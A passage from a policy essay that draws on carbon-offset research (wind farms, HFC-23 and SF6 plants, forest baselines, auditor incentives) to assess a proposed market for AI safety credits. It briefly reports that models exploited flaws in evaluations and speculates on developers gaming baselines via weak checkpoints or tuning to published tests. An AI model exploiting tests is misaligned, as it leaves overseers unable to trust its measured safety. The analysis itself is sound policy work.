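| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Gas produced with and without credits |

Both zeros are less certain than they look, because the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect and Probst and colleagues counted that as no effect. Some of the Chinese wind farms may well have needed the money.

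The sample also covers only 19% of the credits issued by the main carbon programmes. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of waste management, industrial manufacturing or carbon capture, and their figures don't cover hydropower, one of the largest sources of credits. Most of the studies tested only part of the formula. The cookstove figure, for example, mostly assumes that the projects were additional, so the true share could be lower still. None of the figures accounts for forests that later burn down or for tonnes that two projects both claim. Probst and colleagues therefore regard 812 million as the minimum number of bad credits. That seems right, but the share of real credits among project types nobody has studied could be higher or lower than 16%.

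Researchers also disagree about individual projects. Two teams assessed the same 26 forest projects, and one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real while the other estimated 18.5%. Both estimates imply that most of the credits overall were not real, but the correlation between the teams' results for individual projects was only 0.4, largely because they chose different land for comparison. A registry has to decide how many credits each project gets, and the two teams would often have given it different answers.

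Verra, the registry that issued these forest credits, objects to the whole approach, arguing that developers choose forests under unusual local threat and that the researchers' comparison areas miss this. The objection is reasonable, and newer studies haven't fully answered it. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 52 projects in 12 countries with "synthetic controls", which are weighted blends of other areas. According to Eos, a science magazine, only 13.2% of the credits could be matched to forest that the projects had preserved. But Verra says synthetic controls miss local threats.

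A project can be worthwhile even if most of its credits don't represent real benefits. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that forest projects sold about ten times as many credits as they should have, but that many still slowed deforestation. A donor might be quite happy with that result, but a company that used the credits to offset its emissions would have offset only about a tenth of them.

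### Wind farms that didn't need the money

The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism tried to test every project for additionality, meaning whether it would have gone ahead without credits. The developer of a wind farm had to estimate the farm's rate of return with and without credits. If investors required 12%, say, and the farm would earn 10% without credits and 13% with them, the farm passed. But the developer supplied these numbers, and officials usually had no way to verify them.

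Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, found a way to identify non-additional wind farms in India without estimating anyone's profits. They reasoned that if a developer built a worse wind farm without credits, the better one would have gone ahead without them too. They counted a farm with credits as better than one without credits in the same state and year if it was at least as large, on a site at least as windy, and at least as close to the electricity grid. Size matters because planning costs are much the same for a small farm as for a large one.

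For example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm opened at Jangi, in Gujarat, in 2011 with support from carbon credits. Ten miles away, at Surajbari, another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm the same year without credits. The Surajbari site offered about 5% less power per megawatt and was three miles farther from the nearest substation. If the Surajbari farm was worth building without credits, the Jangi farm almost certainly was too.

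Of the 476 Indian wind farms with credits, 257 had at least one worse farm nearby that was built without them. Those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum for the share that went to farms that would have been profitable without credits, because some of those farms may have had no worse neighbour. Any farms missing from the data could only have lowered the count.

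The method assumes that the farms had no important hidden differences. For example, the Surajbari developer might have had unusually cheap land. Calel and colleagues checked for this by comparing farms in the same village, with turbines from the same manufacturer, or with similar kinds of developer, and the result held up. To overturn it, a hidden factor would have to correlate almost perfectly with both which farms needed help and which ones got it.

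Choosing projects by lottery would have given fewer credits to these obviously profitable farms. Calel and colleagues mainly blame the institutions for the poor selection. Indian officials wanted projects that would contribute most to development, which often meant large farms in good locations, and the mechanism's board could do little to check applications. Wind power in India had seemed a promising case because analysts expected high construction costs to hold developers back.

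### Who signs up

California's carbon market shows that a strict legal definition doesn't prevent adverse selection. Under the state's rules, credited work must go beyond both what the law requires and what would, on cautious assumptions, have happened anyway. In practice, most forest projects earn credits for holding more carbon than the regional average for their forest type. If the average is 100 tonnes per hectare and a landowner already has 130, the landowner can collect credits for most of the extra 30 almost at once, without changing anything.

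Most of the landowners who joined were ones this rule favoured. Probst and colleagues describe a study of 90 US projects, which found that loggers had cut less on the enrolled land than on average land for decades before the projects began. It found no overall change in logging during the projects' first five years, compared with similar land. Timber investment funds logged less, but some other owners logged more.

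Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits of California forest...*, reached a similar conclusion from satellite data on 37 projects in California. Most forests in the northwest of the state had been gaining carbon since at least the mid-1980s, whether or not their owners sold credits. Enrolled forests didn't gain carbon any faster after joining, and logging didn't slow in most of them. Both studies cover only the early years of projects meant to last a century, so some owners may yet spare trees they would otherwise have cut, although the owners have already received many of the credits.

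Sellers' emissions can even rise in a growing industry. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied Chinese manufacturers that sold credits through the Clean Development Mechanism, often for reusing waste heat or making a factory more efficient. The companies had predicted that their emissions would fall by about 20%. Instead, their emissions rose 49% over four years relative to similar companies that hadn't applied. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), a summary by the same economists, adds that companies whose applications the mechanism's board rejected increased their emissions by 25%.

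Chen and colleagues attribute 35 of the 49 percentage points of this increase to selection rather than to the credits. The board rejected projects that looked profitable, so the projects it approved tended to be expensive for their size. A company is more willing to take on an expensive upgrade if it expects to grow, because the upgrade saves more fuel in a busier factory. The board couldn't see those expectations, so it approved fast-growing companies whose emissions were about to rise anyway.

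The projects themselves caused the other 14 points. A more efficient factory can make each product more cheaply, so its owner has a reason to produce more. An additional project, one that happened only because of the credits, could therefore still increase emissions. The 14-point figure depends on an economic model and is less certain than the 49%, which comes from a direct comparison of companies. Chen and colleagues estimate that the damage from the extra emissions was about four times the gains to the companies that traded the credits.

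Safety work could have the same effect. Suppose a new monitor halves the chance that each AI agent damages a customer's files, and customers respond by running three times as many agents. Total damage would rise by half, even though each agent was safer.

### Paying for eight projects to get two

To see where the money from credits goes, suppose there are ten possible safety projects that cost $10 million each. The projects are worth different amounts to the companies that could carry them out, and a company goes ahead if it at least breaks even. A credit pays $3 million.

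| Value to the company | Number of projects | Without credits | With credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 11 | 2 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 10 | 2 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 8 | 2 | Doesn't happen | Goes ahead |
| 5 | 2 | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |

Eight projects earn credits, but only the two worth 8 each to their companies are additional. Buyers therefore pay 24 for two additional projects, or 12 each, which is more than a project costs. If the registry had known how much each project was worth to its company, it could have paid 2 to each of those two and spent only 4.

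A higher price wouldn't solve this. If a credit paid 5, all ten projects would go ahead, but buyers would spend 50 to get four new ones, or 12.5 each. Stricter paperwork could make matters worse. If applying for credits cost a company 1.5, the two projects worth 8 would no longer break even. Companies would still apply for the six profitable ones, so buyers would pay 18 and get no new projects.

If the buyers were donors, the wasted money would just move from one organisation to another. Calel and colleagues point out that offsets are worse than an ordinary subsidy here, because the buyer uses the credit as permission to do more harm. If each credit let a buyer skip one required safety project, the industry would gain two projects and lose eight.

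The record of carbon credits is worse than this example, in which a quarter of the credits are real. Suppose a buyer skips 100 units of required safety work and hands in 100 credits, of which 16% are real:

change in total work = 16 − 100 = −84

If companies use 100 credits to skip 100 units of safety work, but only 16% of the credits represent work that wouldn't have happened anyway, the industry would do 84 units less safety work than if the credits had never existed. A regulator could require 625 credits for every 100 units skipped, since 16% of 625 is 100. But it would have to know the percentage in advance, and no one knows what it would be for AI.

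### Safety work that sells

Much of AI companies' safety work probably belongs in the top half of that table, because safer models are easier to sell. Tsoy's model shows why. A business that uses an AI model has costs per unit of

c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the amount of data used for safety training, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the cost of accidents, such as bad advice that loses customers, and it shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on β. A company that cares only about profit will keep adding safety data until the next batch costs more than it saves. This includes training a model to avoid toxic language, refuse to give unqualified advice, and refuse to help with misconduct, all of which would look like credible safety work on an application for credits.

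So the baseline for this kind of work is well above zero and rising. In Tsoy's model, the most profitable level of safety training generally goes up with the size of the market. As AI sales grow, companies will do more of this work for their own reasons, and a registry that kept last year's baseline would give them credits for that increase.

The same model shows a problem that an additionality test would miss. Companies that build products on an AI model can add their own safety training, and they do less of it when the provider does more. Suppose the most profitable total for each company is 60 units. If the provider supplies 20, each company adds 40. If credits then persuade the provider to supply 50, each company adds only 10, and the total is still 60. The provider's extra work depended on the credits, but the finished products are no safer. In the formula used by Probst and colleagues,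 this would count as leakage. The problem applies to the everyday failures that Tsoy models. The provider's customers are much less likely to be paying for protection against a catastrophe, so credits would displace less of their spending there.

### Too few companies to compare

The carbon studies identified projects that would have happened anyway by comparing sellers with non-sellers. Calel and colleagues had data on 1,346 wind farms, 870 of them without credits. They also considered studying China, but they couldn't identify any wind farms there that had been built without support from credits, so they had no comparison group. A market for AI safety credits could easily have the same problem, because there are only a few frontier developers and all of them might sign up.

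Even if some companies stayed out, there would be too few to tell whether the credits worked. Suppose one of six frontier developers sells credits, and its safety work then grows more than that of the other five. If the credits had no effect, there would still be a one-in-six chance of this result. Researchers usually want that chance to be no more than one in twenty. With only one seller, the comparison would need at least 20 companies to meet that standard.

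Comparing a company with its own past doesn't work well either, because AI companies change quickly. A developer might have 1,000 employees, including 100 safety researchers, and a year later have 2,000 employees, including 200 safety researchers. If the registry uses last year's number as the baseline, it will issue credits for 100 extra researchers, although the developer has only kept safety at a tenth of its staff. The fastest-growing developers would earn the most credits, just as the Clean Development Mechanism's board ended up favouring fast-growing Chinese manufacturers. A baseline that grew with the company would fix this mistake, but only if safety work would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the company.

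A registry could get better evidence from a lottery among projects, which are much easier to find in large numbers than frontier developers. It might approve 40 proposed projects of similar quality, offer credits to 20 of them at random, and check a year later how many of the other 20 had gone ahead anyway. If 15 had, it would know that about three quarters of such projects don't need the money. Developers would have to accept losing at random, and some might postpone a losing project in the hope of winning the next round.

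### A list of eligible work

A registry could also publish a list of the kinds of work that qualify, instead of asking each company to prove its intentions. For carbon credits, Probst and colleagues suggest accepting only project types that are very likely to be additional and for which the money from credits makes a real difference. After criticism, Verra and another registry, the Gold Standard, stopped accepting wind farms in most countries. But a list does little good if sellers can go to another registry, and the newer Global Carbon Council still accepts wind farms.

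Some evidence suggests that stricter checks on individual projects would not be enough. In a 2024 draft of their paper, Chen and colleagues used their model to predict that if the board approved only projects with lower expected profits, about 30% of the credits would still go to companies that didn't need them. The tougher rule would discourage companies that needed the money about as much as those that didn't.

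For AI, the list should favour work that brings a company little private benefit. Customers don't pay for work they can't see, competitors can copy whatever a company publishes, and no company would bear the full cost of a catastrophe. By that reasoning, the following kinds of work are among the least likely to be done for profit:

- testing other companies' models, including those that anyone can download, and publishing the results
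- repeating another developer's safety experiments to see whether they hold up
- releasing and maintaining free safety tools that competitors can use
- studying dangers that would arise only in models much more capable than today's

The list would exclude training a model to refuse harmful requests, protecting customers' data and stopping agents from being hijacked, because customers want all three. Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons is harder to classify. It takes deliberate effort and makes the model slightly less useful, but a company might do it anyway to avoid a scandal. Alder's monitor is also hard to classify, because it could help Alder sell more agents. The registry might therefore pay only the cost of making it public.

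Such a list could get buyers more new projects for their money. Suppose that in the invented market six of the projects mainly improve products, with values of 12, 12, 11, 11, 10 and 8, and the other four mainly benefit outsiders, with values of 10, 8, 5 and 5. If only the second group qualifies and a credit pays 5, all four go ahead. Buyers spend 20 and get three new projects, whereas under the open system they spend 24 and get two. The list excludes one worthwhile product project, the one worth 8, but that loss is small if the registry has sorted the projects correctly.

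The list of eligible work would need regular revision. Work that nobody would pay for this year could become a selling point or a legal requirement next year, and should then come off the list. Companies that earn credits from it would lobby to keep it on. The payment must also be large enough to change a company's decision. Credits often brought wind farms too little money, compared with their electricity sales, to affect whether anyone built the farms. A rich AI developer may be even harder to influence, since it is often short of researchers and chips rather than cash.

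A list of eligible project types is probably a better test of additionality than a developer's own account of what it would have done, but a registry can't use it to decide how many credits each project should get. Factories rarely have a commercial reason to destroy SF6 or HFC-23, so both kinds of project would qualify for almost any list. Yet only 16% of the SF6 credits represented real emission cuts, because the plants produced more of the gas once they could earn credits by destroying it.

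## How companies could game the baseline

The SF6 plants changed how they operated, and their baselines rose as a result. Cedar, by contrast, had no influence over its baseline. It earned eight credits too many because the registry gave every developer a baseline of 14%, and better data would have reduced that error. Better data may not help when a seller can move its own baseline, because the data describe a factory or a model that the seller has already adjusted. The error also tends to grow with the price of credits, since a higher price gives the seller more reason to make those adjustments.

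### Making gas in order to burn it

Chemical plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, also produce some HFC-23 as waste. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burned one tonne earned 11,700 credits. *Approaches for AM0001*, by the mechanism's technical advisers on the CDM Methodologies Panel, gives the economics. In 2011 these credits sold for about $7 each, while running an incinerator cost about $0.01 per credit. Burning a tonne therefore cost about $117 and brought in about $82,000 before tax. A new incinerator cost about $8 million, which a plant could recover by burning about 100 tonnes.

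The same advisers, the CDM Methodologies Panel, had observed in an earlier paper, *Note on AM0001*, that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. The rules already contained two limits. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest yearly total between 2000 and 2004. The waste gas it claimed could not exceed 3% of that output, or its own lowest yearly rate from the same period if that was lower.

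The plants seem to have treated these limits as targets. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, reviewed monitoring reports from 19 projects. Before the plants could sell credits, their waste rates ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often changed considerably from year to year. Once they could, 11 plants kept their waste rates steadily at or just above the limit. According to the panel, 12 plants stopped making refrigerant when they reached the output limit. One had been making 15 to 20 tonnes a day, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

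The strongest evidence comes from two plants that used up their yearly allowance early and could earn no credits for some months. Both produced less waste in those months. The Changshu Haike plant in China averaged a waste rate of 1.1% over five months while making refrigerant at its usual pace. Its lowest rate before crediting was 1.64%, so it could claim credits for 16.4 tonnes of waste gas per 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant when it apparently needed to produce only 11. About a third of its credits would then be unearned. Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market researcher, reported the same drop at these two plants in a 2011 study that Probst and colleagues later used. Two plants are a small sample, and waste rates also depend on the age of the catalyst and how hard the plant is running, but both plants improved just when the credits stopped, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

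Russian plants sold credits under weaker rules through Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for countries with their own emissions caps. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?*, report that waste gas jumped at all four plants studied exactly when more waste began to earn more credits. At HaloPolymer's plant in Perm, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. If 2% was the right baseline, about 88% of the credits for that gas represented no real reduction in emissions. Two projects claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes of SF6 emissions a year, although Russia's national inventory never showed more than 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007.

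Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received a total of 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of the credits issued while no limits on waste applied. Two of the projects initially used limits but dropped them just as the HFC-23 scandal in the Clean Development Mechanism was making news. Those two projects provide the best evidence that the limits mattered, because the gas and the factories were the same before and after the change.

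Of the HFC-23 credits, 68% were real, compared with 16% of the SF6 credits. Both gases were easy to meter, but metering the gas a plant burned can't establish why the plant made it. Most HFC-23 credits came from plants with limits on waste, which probably explains part of the difference. The size of the gap is uncertain because both percentages rest on only a few plants.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), however, found in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the HFC-23 projects may have had little effect on total emissions on average. They examined 12 projects in China and Mexico, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). Some plants had increased their refrigerant output during the years that set the baseline and then earned too many credits. Others earned too few, because the market grew and their old baselines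 fell below what they would have emitted. These plants took part anyway because the profits were so large. Munnings and colleagues doubted that the result would hold for projects with higher costs. Most AI safety work would be in that group.

### Changing the rules

The mechanism's advisers eventually proposed replacing each plant's own waste rate with a common baseline of 1.0%, which no operator could raise by running its factory badly. According to CDM Watch (2011), an earlier draft also replaced the highest past output with the average, so that one unusually busy year would count for less.

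This fix also created a new way to cheat, which the advisers noticed in time. They wanted to let a plant use 1.2% if it also burned the waste from production lines that couldn't earn credits. For a plant making 30,000 tonnes of refrigerant, the extra 0.2 percentage points would be worth 702,000 credits a year. To qualify, it would have to burn at least that much waste from the other lines, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. If its only other line made 2,000 tonnes with 2% waste, it would reach just 468,000, but it could reach 702,000 by raising that line's waste to 3%. The advisers therefore proposed a minimum size for the other lines and counted any gas that escaped from them against the plant.

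The 68% figure doesn't show whether the 1.0% baseline worked, because most plants stopped requesting credits before that baseline applied to them. A campaign group noted in a PR Newswire statement, *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*, that plants could keep the old rules until their current crediting periods ended. One project in Ulsan, South Korea, stood to receive up to 4.3 million credits that way. In June 2011, before the advisers had finished revising the baseline, the European Commission banned HFC-23 credits from the European market starting in 2013, through *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011). The Commission argued that the high returns encouraged plants to make as much refrigerant as the rules allowed, and that their past revenue should be enough to pay for burning the gas. Demand for the credits collapsed, and most plants stopped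 requesting them.

### Choosing the forest next door

The developer of a forest project can raise its baseline without cutting down extra trees. Under Verra's older rules, the developer chose a reference area when the project began and used past deforestation there to predict what would happen to the project's forest.

Suppose a project protects 10,000 hectares of forest and loses 40 hectares a year. The developer considers three reference areas, which have been losing 0.5%, 1% and 2% of their forest a year. Those rates give baselines of 50, 100 and 200 hectares, so the project can claim to save 10, 60 or 160 hectares a year. If the first area is the most similar to the project, choosing the third multiplies the credits by 16. The developer could do this using accurate satellite data and without making any false statements.

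Thales West and colleagues tested such baselines by comparing projects with similar land that wasn't enrolled. Probst and colleagues calculate from West's data that only 8.2% of the credits from 32 projects were real. Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues studied 35 projects, some of them the same, and their results imply that 42% of the credits were real. Tang and colleagues found 13.2%, which is much closer to 8.2%. Neither West's team nor Guizar-Coutiño's checked how much carbon the forests held, which developers can also estimate in their own favour. In a sample of 12 projects, developers' estimates of carbon per hectare were 23% to 30% higher than those in the scientific literature.

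These gaps do not prove that developers meant to cheat. A developer who honestly expected a new road to bring loggers would also have set a high baseline, and been wrong if the road was never built. The gas plants are better evidence of gaming because their behaviour changed when the credits started and stopped. The motive hardly matters to a buyer, though. If the rules allow several defensible baselines, developers who choose the highest will have more credits to sell and can undercut the others.

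### What gaming could look like in AI

Since nobody sells safety credits yet, nobody has gamed them, and what follows is mostly inference from other markets and from ordinary AI testing.

The easiest trick would probably be to submit a weak first version. Counting the improvement between a model's first and final versions avoids comparing different companies, but it lets the developer choose the starting point. Suppose Cedar has a checkpoint, a saved copy of its half-trained model, that cheats 20% of the time. Cedar already has this weak version, whereas the gas plants had to make the gas. As before, its finished model would cheat 6% of the time without credits and 4% with them. Measured from the checkpoint, Cedar earns 16 credits, but only two are for a reduction that the credits caused.

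Companies have already chosen which version of a model to submit to a public ranking. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. That version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, came second, but Meta released a different version to the public. Unlike Meta, which had a reason to show its best version, a company selling credits would have a reason to show a bad version first, to set a low baseline, and a good one later.

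A developer could also delay a safeguard. If a registry announced that this year's cheating rate would be the baseline for next year's credits, a developer with a finished monitor would gain by leaving it switched off until January. Kollmuss and colleagues report that the Clean Development Mechanism's board had a similar concern about nitric acid plants, which emit the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide (N2O). In 2013 the board withdrew two crediting methods for these plants because they might discourage owners from making improvements that would have paid for themselves. Delaying an AI safeguard would be worse in one respect, because customers would spend the year without protection that already existed.

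Training a model to pass the credited test is a simpler way to game the baseline. If a registry pays for results on 25 published scenarios, a developer can generate thousands of similar ones and train on them. The model may then stop deleting shared files in the test but still delete customers' databases. The AI Security Institute found models exploiting flaws in tests in all of its capability evaluations, even with no credits at stake. Credits would give developers a reason not to look hard for such cheating.

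The closest parallel to the Russian factories would be a developer that released a risky product and then earned credits for repairing it. For example, it could launch an agent with permission to delete any file on a customer's computer, then sell credits for restricting that permission. No known case fits this description, and it would be an expensive way to cheat. The seller's profit from any such scheme is roughly

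profit = credit price × extra credits − cost of creating the risk − cost of removing it

For HFC-23, both costs were tiny compared with the revenue. A dangerous agent could drive away its maker's customers and lead to lawsuits, so the scheme would be worthwhile only if the credits were very valuable. A weak checkpoint costs almost nothing, so companies would be tempted to use one at almost any credit price. It would harm nobody directly, but buyers might use the false credits to skip real safety work.

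### Can the rules be repaired?

Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) reviewed about 25 years of evidence in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* and concluded that most offsets cannot be fixed. They blame the design of the market rather than a few dishonest sellers, and argue that even well-designed rules have failed to stop gaming. They quote a former offset developer who complained that rule-writers forget the "1,000 smart people next door" who will try to game the rules. They would give up on offsets from forest protection, changes in forest management, renewable energy and soil carbon. The exceptions include landfill gas capture and some cookstove projects, where they think careful accounting could fix the remaining problems.

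Verra argues that its critics are judging old credits. Its *Response to Corporate Accountability Report on the Voluntary Carbon Market* pointed out that Verra had not yet issued any credits under its new methods for forests and cookstoves. Studies of the old methods can't show whether the new ones work, but after two decades of reforms that mostly disappointed, it seems fair to ask for results before trusting the new methods.

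A better argument for reform comes from the nitric acid plants, because European countries set baselines for the same industry in different ways.

| Country | Baseline, in kg of N2O per tonne of acid | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2.50, falling to 1.85 in 2012 | European pollution standard |
| Finland | 2.50, falling to 1.85 in 2012 | European pollution standard |
| Poland | 4.40 to 4.77 | Measurements at the plant |
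| Romania | 7.50 to 13.47 | Measurements at the plants |

Kollmuss and colleagues judge that the strict baselines in most of Western Europe probably gave plants too few credits. Projects went ahead anyway, because removing the gas typically cost only about €1 to €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. So a credit scheme can resist gaming when someone other than the seller sets a strict baseline and the work is cheap. The generous baselines were mostly in countries with a large surplus of emission rights under the Kyoto Protocol, which had little reason to be strict. A government that wanted to attract AI companies might be lax about safety baselines for similar reasons.

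A standard baseline would carry over to AI with some changes. If the registry used the average cheating rate of five developers, one of them could let its own rate rise by ten points and lift everyone's baseline by two. So the registry should leave a seller's own models out of its baseline. Two developers could still agree to help each other, but that would be harder to arrange and hide. A standard baseline would not prevent adverse selection. California's forest programme over-credited landowners even though its designers had tried to avoid the Clean Development Mechanism's mistakes.

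A strict baseline would also discourage more safety work in AI than it did emissions cuts in the chemical industry. An HFC-23 plant could lose two thirds of its credits and still make a large profit. Dogwood, which cut its cheating rate from 25% to 16%, would have less room. Suppose the work cost $4.5 million and each percentage point of improvement earns one credit, which sells for $1 million. With a baseline of 25%, Dogwood would earn $9 million and do the work. If the registry cautiously set the baseline at 18%, Dogwood would earn $2 million and probably wouldn't do it.

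Another fix is to keep updating the baseline from a control group, so that a forest project earns credits only if it loses fewer trees than similar land does in the same years. The developer can't know in advance how the similar land will do. There are too few AI companies to compare one with another, but a registry could make the comparison within one company for common, minor harms. Alder could run its monitor on all its customers' agents but let it intervene with only a random half, and just record its alarms for the rest. The difference in damage between the two halves would measure the monitor's effect in real use. It wouldn't show whether Alder would have built the monitor without the credits, and nobody should run this experiment with a safeguard against biological weapons.

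Discounts are a poor defence against gaming. If the registry cancels half of all credits, Cedar's 16 become eight, and an honest developer with two real credits is left with one. Cedar can make up the loss by choosing an even worse checkpoint as its baseline, while the honest developer has nothing to adjust. Discounts in forest markets have also been too small. Romm and colleagues cite a review of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, which looked at how much each had deducted for deforestation that moved elsewhere. Of these, 29 claimed that none had moved, and another 28 made a median deduction of only 6%. Published estimates of how much logging shifts elsewhere through the timber market are typically above 70%.

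Quality labels are meant to help buyers avoid bad credits. The best known comes from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which approves or rejects whole crediting methods. In November 2024 two members of its expert panel, one of them a former co-chair, resigned over the Council's approval of new forest methods. Verra replied that only four of the 26 experts had disagreed, but a majority can't settle whether a method will overstate results once developers start using it. A label also helps only if buyers care about quality. Romm and colleagues report that the 20 companies that used the most offsets between 2020 and 2023 got 87% of them from project types with a high risk of over-crediting. A label for AI credits could reject weak tests, but an approved test would still produce a misleading result if Cedar chose the checkpoint.

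The Paris Agreement's new credit market, the successor to the Clean Development Mechanism, requires projects to be additional and to account for emissions they push elsewhere. Romm and colleagues reply that nearly every existing registry would say it already does this, and that hundreds of millions of credits from the old mechanism are likely to move into the new market. For AI safety credits, too, a principle such as "credits must be real" does little until someone turns it into a number that the seller can't choose.

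For AI, the most useful such rule might be to measure improvement from the company's last publicly sold model rather than from a checkpoint. A developer could still lower that baseline by selling a worse model, but it would lose customers to rivals while that model was on the market. The registry could add private test scenarios that change every round. Neither rule would stop a developer from delaying a safeguard that customers don't notice, so the registry would also need to refuse credits for any work finished before the developer applied.

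The baseline should also expire quickly. HFC-23 projects could use waste rates from 2000 to 2004 as their baseline for up to 21 years, and when the rules changed, existing projects kept the old rules until their next renewal. A safety baseline might be out of date after six months. Developers would object that they can't plan a two-year project around a number that may change four times. The registry could partly address this by guaranteeing the price of a credit for two years while remaining free to revise the baseline.

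## Who would check the claims

Most of these rules need someone to enforce them. A registry can refuse credits for work finished before the developer applied, but a verifier has to look inside the company to learn when the work ended. The verifier's decision can be worth a lot of money to the seller. Alder's verifier accepted 28,000 hours, which gave Alder 18 credits worth $150,000 each. A stricter verifier might have accepted only 24,000 because the monitor also helps sell AI agents, and Alder would have lost $600,000. If an audit normally costs $100,000, Alder would make more money by paying a lenient verifier $200,000 than by getting a strict audit for free.

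### Who pays the verifier in carbon markets

Sellers of carbon credits choose their own auditors from a list approved by the registry, and pay their fees. The auditor must judge whether a project would have happened anyway, whether it has pushed emissions elsewhere and whether its benefits will last. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* points out that these things usually cannot be measured directly. Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the environmental news site Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit.

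Almost everyone involved in carbon crediting gains when a project claims more credits. The developer has more to sell, and the verifier is more likely to get the next contract. Verra, the largest registry, charges fees that rise with the number of credits claimed. Buyers get a bigger supply. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) treats these financial ties as a core weakness of the voluntary carbon market. The people who lose from inflated claims are those harmed by the extra emissions, and they have no part in hiring the verifier.

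Giles and Coglianese (2025) argued in a *Science* editorial that the carbon market's reliance on auditors is misplaced. Their longer report examined 95 Verra projects already known to have received too many credits for protecting forests, handing out cookstoves or changing how farmers grow rice. They wanted to know whether a few bad auditors had approved them all. Of the 33 auditors on Verra's list, 21 (64%) had taken part in at least one of the projects' 305 audits, according to the replies to critics that REDD-Monitor published in *Caveat emptor*.

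Verra objected that the sample consisted of known failures and covered less than 4% of its 2,485 registered projects. By Verra's own count, four verifiers issued most of the project approvals where problems had come to light. Verra had suspended four firms over 37 rice projects, and it blamed the cookstove cases on alleged fraud by a developer's former chief executive. It also said its staff review every audit before it issues credits, and that since 2024 it has scored verifiers on accuracy and consistency.

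One bad project is enough to put a verifier on the list behind the 64% figure, so a busy firm will probably end up there even if it is honest. For example, a firm that misses a serious problem in 2% of its audits has an 87% chance of missing at least one in 100 audits. If 95 developers had each picked one of the 33 firms at random, about 31 firms would have appeared on the list. The bad audits were therefore more concentrated than chance would predict. This fits Verra's account, but it may also be because some firms do more audits than others.

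Giles and Coglianese reply that they never meant the sample to be representative. Their study can't show how often verifiers fail, or that the way developers pay them causes the failures. But it does show that at least 21 firms helped audit projects with inflated claims, so suspending four of them would not solve the problem.

Verra also argues that a verifier's job is only to check whether a project followed the rules. The verifiers' trade association similarly says that whoever runs the programme is responsible for the integrity of the credits. This is a fair description of the work, but such a limited check gives buyers less protection than they might expect. An honest verifier could measure every tree on a Californian estate and still approve credits for carbon that had been there for decades, because the state's rules allow it.

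### An experiment with 473 factories

Verra defended the system by asking who would pay for an audit if not the party that wants the certificate. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested one answer. Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting factories there to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

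Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for some of the factories. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, two large cities. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

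- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

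Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that soot and dust from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of them. In the back-checks, only 19% of the factories were in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

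Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the factories under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories.

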